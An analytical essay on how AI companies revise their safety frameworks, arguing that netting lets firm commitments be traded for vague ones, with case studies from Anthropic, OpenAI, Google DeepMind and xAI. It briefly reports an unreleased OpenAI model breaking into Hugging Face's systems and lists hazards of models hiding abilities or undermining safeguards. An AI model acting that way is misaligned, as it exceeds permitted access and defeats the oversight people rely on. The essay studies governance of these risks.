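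Anthropic has also kept to the roadmap's schedule. By April, it had launched its planned long-shot security projects and replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals. It met its goal on finding jailbreaks almost three months early. That goal covered classifiers for chemical and biological weapons, but Anthropic describes comparing its system with bounties on the biological classifiers, so the test may have been narrower than the goal.

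These results favour the rewrite more than its critics expected, and a reviewer in 2027 could reasonably give the reports and the roadmap more credit than a screener could have in February 2026. But they are only weak evidence on whether the gains make up for the lost pause commitment, because the company can meet a report deadline without holding back a model.

### Crossing the threshold in November 2026

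That question became more pressing when Anthropic concluded that it had met the threshold for automated research. Zinner (2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*) traced the announcement to a 10 November filing for the company's IPO. Anthropic based the finding on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. According to a document published the day before, its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold, though with some uncertainty.

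The earlier evidence had been close to the threshold. The August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic hadn't crossed the threshold by July.

On the usual reading of Anthropic's old policy, a dramatic acceleration of AI research required security against state-backed attackers. Less than nine months after dropping that requirement, Anthropic expected such an acceleration, so the deleted commitments would probably have mattered. Under its current policy, it plans to log and analyse all critical AI development work, pursue ambitious security research and test its models systematically for misalignment, but it doesn't have to reach the higher security standard first.

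It is also unclear whether external review is now mandatory. The policy requires it when a heavily redacted report covers a model that crosses the threshold, but Anthropic says its expected progress has crossed the threshold and hasn't named a model that has. A summary table in the policy lists external review as required at this threshold without mentioning redactions, but a footnote says the table adds no commitments to those elsewhere in the document. The ambiguity may not matter if Anthropic continues to invite METR, but the offset isn't very firm if it depends on how the company reads a footnote.

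Outsiders can't easily check the finding either. Zinner reports that the material Anthropic kept METR from publishing included forecasts for future models, the kind of evidence the finding depends on. Anthropic said it made the redactions to protect information that could speed up other developers, which is a legitimate reason. The redactions still show that a transparency commitment can weaken when people most want to use it.

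On 30 November, Anthropic moved the main training of its next model from November to January to gain time for security work. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported the delay, and Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), quoting TechCrunch, put it at six weeks or more. Anthropic therefore delayed training as well as pausing releases, both of which the old policy had covered.

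Amodei still calls a general halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he supports laws that would set speed limits on AI self-improvement and govern the pace of the most advanced work. He describes Anthropic's voluntary steps as a start that the company hopes to formalise over time. If Anthropic writes a duty to delay training into the policy, that duty would replace the lost pause commitment far more closely than anything in version 3.0 does.

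### OpenAI's revisions of 2025 and 2026

In its April 2025 revision of the Preparedness Framework, its safety framework, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk and left it to the company's rules on how its models behave and how people may use them. OpenAI also added reports on whether safeguards are good enough and a list of further hazards to research, including models that hide their abilities or undermine their safeguards.

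OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework, arguing that it wasn't the right place to deal with the risk. Under the conditional view, the new reports can't offset this removal because they don't address persuasion. OpenAI's usage rules might, since they concern the same hazard, but they don't stop the company from releasing a dangerously persuasive model. A strict screener would flag the change, while a net screener could pass it by judging persuasion a minor danger compared with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

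The revision also allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

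This clause loosens the framework but also limits the loosening. Its test of overall risk is a kind of netting, but the other conditions would still apply if OpenAI's estimate were too favourable. The requirement to remain more protective than a rival is weak if that rival has almost no safeguards. OpenAI, like Anthropic in its rewrite, cites competitors' conduct as the justification, and the public acknowledgement doesn't replace any safeguard that OpenAI removes.

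In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI described a further rewrite. It added safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough, and reviews at each stage as a model moves from research to staff use to public release. The rewrite would pass under all three positions if it weakened no commitment. To check this, a screener would have to compare the new framework with the 2025 text commitment by commitment, including the conditions on relaxing safeguards when a rival is careless.

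The safety cases need care in that comparison. In version 3.0, Anthropic similarly stopped listing the controls that future models would need and asked for strong arguments instead, because it found fixed lists too rigid. An argument can cover dangers that a list omits. But outsiders can more easily check whether a company has installed a listed control than whether its argument is strong. If a safety case replaced a specific safeguard, a strict or conditional screener would therefore send the exchange to review.

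## Whether netting lets hard commitments be traded for soft ones

A developer gains freedom when it replaces a specific safeguard with a safety case, because outsiders find a safety case harder to check. A screener who compares only what each commitment would achieve if kept will miss this. The developer could then keep replacing commitments that constrain it with broader ones that don't, and pass the screening each time.

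### What makes a commitment hard

The hardness of a commitment depends on at least seven things: its trigger, the action it requires, its deadline, how much discretion the developer keeps, whether outsiders can verify compliance, what consequences a breach would have, and how easily the developer can amend the text.

xAI, which makes the Grok models, published a framework in August 2025 with a numerical limit on dishonesty. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that the framework ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. Google DeepMind's framework contains a much softer statement about updating its safety cases. Version 2.0 said the company would update them, while version 3.0 says they "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring",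 as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out.

| Part | xAI's limit on lying | Google DeepMind's safety case updates |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Strong: a score above 50 per cent | Weak: the company thinks an update necessary |
| Required action | Strong: no deployment | Weak: the company "may" update |
| Deadline | Strong: before release | Weak: none |
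| Limits on discretion | Partial: xAI decides which models the limit covers | Weak: almost none |
| Outside verification | Strong: others can test a released model | Weak: no promise to publish the evidence |
| Cost of breach | Weak: mainly bad press in 2025 | Weak: a breach is hard to identify |
| Difficulty of amendment | Weak: xAI can rewrite its framework | Weak: so can Google DeepMind |

The two commitments differ on everything except the penalty for breach and how hard they are to amend, which depend less on wording than on who enforces the framework and who controls it. California now allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation. A company with revenue of $20 billion a year, which Gallagher says Anthropic was reportedly nearing in 2026, takes in that much in under half an hour. Companies can easily amend their frameworks even under the international pledges they made in Seoul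 in 2024. Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a company's approach "may evolve" if it publishes its reasons.

Adding up the grades wouldn't measure how hard a commitment is, because some parts are useless without others. A reporting duty can score well on trigger, deadline and verification without requiring any action against the danger. A precise trigger achieves little if the developer only has to consider acting. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the 12 company frameworks they assessed use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when they discuss pausing development.

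### Why a simple tally misleads

A rough measure of a commitment's worth is

worth = *k* × *s*,

where *k* is the chance that the developer keeps the commitment when doing so is costly, and *s* is the amount of risk it removes if kept.

Suppose a developer has a hard commitment that would remove two points of risk and has a *k* of 0.9. It proposes to replace this with a soft commitment that would remove four points but has a *k* of only 0.3. The hard commitment is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 points and the soft one 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, so the exchange loses 0.6 points. A screener who ignores *k* would mistake the exchange for a gain of two points.

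For the exchange to break even, the developer would have to keep the soft commitment 45 per cent of the time, or the hard one only 60 per cent of the time. A screener can't determine either figure from the text.

A company can easily keep a soft commitment to publish risk reports on schedule in a year when the findings are reassuring. Keeping it is harder when an honest report would delay a profitable release or alarm customers, and *k* is the chance that the company publishes an honest report in that situation.

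### Random errors and optimistic ones

Even a screener who tries to account for *k* will make mistakes. Suppose the true net effects of revisions follow a standard normal distribution, so the average revision has no net effect. The screener sees the true effect plus an independent error drawn from the same distribution, and passes the revision if the total is positive.

Half of all revisions pass, and a quarter of those are harmful. A plot of each revision's true effect against its error shows why. The points form a round cloud centred on zero. The passing revisions fill 180 degrees of the cloud, and the harmful ones among them fill 45 degrees.

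Suppose the developer supplies the estimates and they are also one unit too favourable. About 76 per cent of revisions then pass, and about 38 per cent of those are harmful. For every 100 revisions proposed, the number of harmful ones that pass rises from about 13 to 29.

The results depend on good and bad revisions being equally common. If most revisions are improvements, a smaller share of those that pass will be harmful. The bias is still a realistic worry, because ignoring *k* makes every exchange of a hard commitment for a soft one look better than it is. These errors add up over many revisions instead of tending to cancel out as random errors do.

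### How repeated netting wears down a barrier

A hypothetical framework has hard commitments that would remove 10 points of risk if kept, with a *k* of 0.9. In each revision, the developer deletes one point of hard commitments and adds 1.2 points of soft ones with a *k* of 0.3. A screener who ignores *k* sees a gain of 0.2 points each time. After ten revisions, no hard commitments remain. The framework seems to have improved from 10 points to 12, but its real value, accounting for *k*, has fallen from 9 points to 3.6.

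Accurate estimates don't entirely solve this. Suppose two independent barriers stand between a model and a catastrophe. One fails one time in 100 and the other one time in ten, so both fail one time in 1,000. Each revision doubles the failure rate of the first barrier and halves that of the second, which leaves the combined rate unchanged. After six revisions the first barrier fails 64 per cent of the time, and almost everything depends on the second, which now supposedly fails one time in 640. If it really fails one time in 100, the combined rate is

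0.64 × 0.01 = 0.0064,

more than six times the original. A cap on total risk of the kind that nuclear regulators use wouldn't catch the erosion, because the estimated total never moves. A screener would need a minimum standard for each barrier, and would have to compare each revision with the original framework as well as with the latest version.

Some real frameworks have lost precision over successive revisions, or in many places at once. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework softened its wording on safety cases and replaced the names of the councils that oversaw the framework with "appropriate governance function". It also replaced an example of doubling the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress with acceleration from "historical rates", and let the company justify a deployment on the grounds that it would add little to the risk from competitors' models.

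The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades AI companies, also credits the company with extending its framework to manipulation, misalignment and internal use of models. A net screener could reasonably have found that this wider coverage outweighed vaguer wording elsewhere.

xAI's changes were less balanced. Between February and August 2025 it replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments. It had promised to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, and now said that it might. Stelling and colleagues caution that a company can simplify its public text while improving what it does internally, but outsiders can't tell without an explanation of the change.

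People who approve of a revision overall may still dislike part of it. When OpenAI updated its framework in April 2025, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler told followers that it was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" by no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models (models trained further for a particular purpose). But he was happy overall to see the update, according to Fortune (2025). Judged by Adler's overall view, the revision would pass a net test even though it dropped the testing requirement.

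Commitments can also erode from one company to the next. If developers judge their own risk relative to competitors, then when one lowers its standards, it lowers the baseline for the rest. Each company could then show that a weaker commitment adds little risk, even as the industry's total risk keeps rising.

### Whether companies keep voluntary commitments

The most systematic evidence concerns commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 per cent and Apple lowest at 13 per cent.

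The scores varied widely by type of commitment. Companies averaged 92 per cent on marking AI-generated audio and images, but half of them had no models that generate either and so passed automatically. The eight that did averaged 84 per cent. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which also helps sell the models. Companies averaged only 34 per cent on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and two of the 16 could show that they shared information with the government.

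Protection of model weights scored lowest, with an average of 17 per cent. The study's results section gives 22.9 per cent, but that can't be right if 11 companies scored zero and none scored above two-thirds, as the study also reports. According to Stelling and colleagues, the best frameworks are more precise about security than about safeguards against misuse. So the public has the least evidence of compliance where the written commitments are relatively hard. The low score is difficult to interpret, though, because companies have a legitimate reason to keep security details secret.

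These percentages measure what companies disclosed, mostly when little was at stake, and are not estimates of *k*. The scoring was also lenient on vague promises. Meta, for example, got credit for protecting children because it partners with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if companies mainly keep promises that require little of them or help their business.

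The Seoul pledges give a simpler test, because each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by a summit in France in early 2025. By that November, eight of the 20 signatories had not done so, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Publishing a document is easier than holding back a model, so a 60 per cent publication rate is discouraging. But the signatories include smaller companies, and the largest American developers did publish frameworks.

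### When keeping a commitment became costly

Several disputes since 2025 come closer to testing *k*. xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 a week after it published a limit on lying, set at 50 per cent on MASK. The model scored 71.9 per cent. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 per cent, which could mean that the limit had started to work or that xAI had trained the model to pass the test.

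In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, this activated the associated safeguards, although OpenAI lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. The Midas Project objected that OpenAI had apparently not put in place the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required. OpenAI rejected this reading but conceded that its wording was "ambiguous", Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI said it meant those safeguards only for models that can also act independently over long periods, an ability it has no robust way to measure, according to Gallagher. Adler and Mowshowitz thought the text was clear.

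Google had a similar dispute that month. In its framework, it promises new risk evaluations when an update brings a "material increase in performance". Its updated Deep Think mode scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said that its evaluations of the older model still applied, and later said that it had done additional ones.

In each of these cases, the company disputed whether the commitment applied and did not say that it was breaking it. A precise threshold therefore protects less than it appears to if the developer decides which models it covers. A screener assessing hardness should examine a commitment's scope as closely as its trigger.

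OpenAI's handling of its Astra model is better evidence that a hard commitment can hold. In August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the critical threshold for cybersecurity in its framework. It slowed development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework requires, and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security standards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It also paused about two weeks of training and put its largest training run on hold. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) gives the computing overhead of the new monitoring as roughly 20 per cent.

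OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that the model met the critical threshold, although the company could have said only that the evidence was unclear. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to restrict access to its most powerful cyber tools. Karnofsky's account of pressure on risk assessments would lead us to expect the opposite.

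There are reasons to give the episode less weight. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so OpenAI had reasons to slow down regardless of what its framework required. *Did OpenAI's models just breach its own 'red line'?* (Nolan, 2026) reports that outside experts thought the breach had probably already crossed a line at which OpenAI's policies required it to halt development. OpenAI also began rewriting the framework just as its models were reaching the highest thresholds.

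Two weeks after the designation, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised, including on the danger of losing control of a model (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the charge is correct, OpenAI at least partly honoured a demanding duty to slow down but missed a less demanding duty to report. That fits the assumption that hard commitments have a higher *k*, but the evidence comes from only one company in one summer.

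The record on pausing and military work is mixed. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally and had gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses. Yet Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its model, because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Mowshowitz credits the company for that stand, and puts more hope in a company that takes a stand now than in one that promises to take it later.

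None of this gives a value for *k*, because watchdogs collect apparent failures and nobody keeps a list of the times a company quietly honoured a burdensome commitment.

### Evidence from binding rules

Making a commitment legally binding should raise *k*, but Wang and colleagues say that AI rules are too recent for anyone to compare voluntary and mandatory approaches properly. The Future of Life Institute reports that five leading developers published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, which is an early sign of an effect.

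But a company may promise less when the law will enforce its promises. Gallagher criticises Anthropic's separate compliance document for California, which sets out levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. In the formula, the law may have raised *k* and lowered *s*. Binding rules also need enforcement, as the patchy record of air-pollution permits shows.

### Hard commitments that would not survive pressure

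Defenders of an exchange can use the same formula to argue that a hard commitment is worth little if the developer will abandon it. If *k* for the hard commitment in the earlier example is 0.3 instead of 0.9, it is worth 0.6 points, and the soft one is worth twice as much. Gallagher quotes Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in 2024 that policies like Anthropic's "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". Williams and Freund partly accept this reasoning, because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

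A prediction market that seems to support them is weak evidence. Hubinger had thought there was a substantial chance that Anthropic's commitments would at some point force it to pause, and Habryka set up a market on the question. By April 2026 the market put the chance near zero, but Anthropic had already deleted the commitment, so the price is a poor measure of how likely the company was to honour it while it was in force.

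Pressure may also weaken the soft replacement. A company that would break a duty to halt in order to release a model might tone down a risk report for the same reason. If pressure halves both values of *k* in the original example, the hard commitment is worth 0.9 points and the soft one 0.6, so the exchange still makes things worse. The defence works only if pressure weakens the hard commitment much more than the soft one. That might happen, because a halt harms a company more than an embarrassing report does, but anyone using the defence has to argue this for each exchange.

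A screener who accepted the defence too readily would reward unreliable developers, because the less anyone trusted a developer to keep its hard commitments, the less it would have to offer to drop them. A screener might therefore assume that a developer will keep its existing hard commitments, and leave a reviewer to decide whether that assumption is realistic.

The formula also leaves out any deterrent effect a commitment has before anyone tests it. Williams and Freund note that the pause commitment raised the reputational stakes of deploying a model without adequate safeguards.

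### Transparency as a way to strengthen soft commitments

Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says the company misjudged how favourable the environment for policy and coordination would be, but that its new commitments "still have some heft". He cites more verifiable transparency about risks, with third parties involved. Outsiders who can see what a company is doing can put more pressure on it to pursue even a vague goal, which raises *k*. In the original example, the exchange would be worthwhile only if transparency raised *k* for the soft commitment from 0.3 to more than 0.45.

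Transparency may do more for hard commitments than for soft ones. Critics could challenge xAI because they had a numerical limit and a score to compare with it, and OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex because they could read its safety report against a stated requirement. Suppose a framework contains a hard commitment that would remove four points of risk, and outside scrutiny raises *k* from 0.5 to 0.7. The commitment then removes 2.8 points instead of two, so the scrutiny adds 0.8 points. If the developer deletes the commitment in exchange for the scrutiny, it loses those 0.8 points as well as the original two.

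Exposure doesn't settle a dispute, either. No independent body could decide before GPT-5.3-Codex went on sale whether OpenAI had read its framework correctly. Gallagher compares AI unfavourably with American financial reporting, in which a separate standards board writes the accounting rules under a federal regulator's oversight, so a company can't escape an awkward audit by rewriting them. A similar arrangement for AI would make soft commitments firmer because someone other than the developer would amend and interpret them.

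### Discounts and bans

A supporter of netting could keep the method and correct the numbers by discounting soft improvements. In the original example, *k* for the soft commitment is a third of *k* for the hard one. If the screener counts only a third of each soft improvement, the soft commitment's four points become about 1.3, which is less than the two points it replaces, so the revision goes to review. The discount could vary with a company's record, which would reward companies that keep their promises.

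The screener could also demand a margin. In the model with normally distributed effects, requiring a net gain of at least one unit cancels the developer's one-unit bias, and the share of harmful revisions among those that pass falls from 38 per cent back to a quarter. A margin of two units lowers it to about 12 per cent, but only about 42 per cent of beneficial revisions would then pass, compared with 94 per cent without a margin. Developers could learn the size of the margin and inflate their estimates to match.

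A ban on hard-for-soft exchanges at screening is harder to game by overstating benefits, because it applies however large the claimed benefit is. The screener could still set one hard commitment against another, or one soft goal against another. Any revision that used a soft improvement to excuse a hard loss would go to review, where the developer could argue that the old commitment was unrealistic. Revision B would go to review because it replaces a duty to halt with a duty to publish reports. Revision A could avoid review only if its promise of deeper tests were as definite as the testing dates it replaced.

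A ban requires someone to sort commitments into hard and soft, but many fall in between. The screener could instead compare the old and new texts on each of the seven parts and refuse credit if any had become weaker. xAI's change from "would" to "may" would be enough for refusal because it weakened the part on discretion. The screener would also refuse credit to a developer that kept its threshold but narrowed the range of models it covered.

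Neither remedy prevents a series of small exchanges between hard commitments from gradually weakening one barrier, since each exchange might pass on its own. Preventing this still requires a minimum standard for each barrier. A ban, like strict screening, might also discourage developers from making hard commitments. A discount would discourage them less because it still allows some trades.
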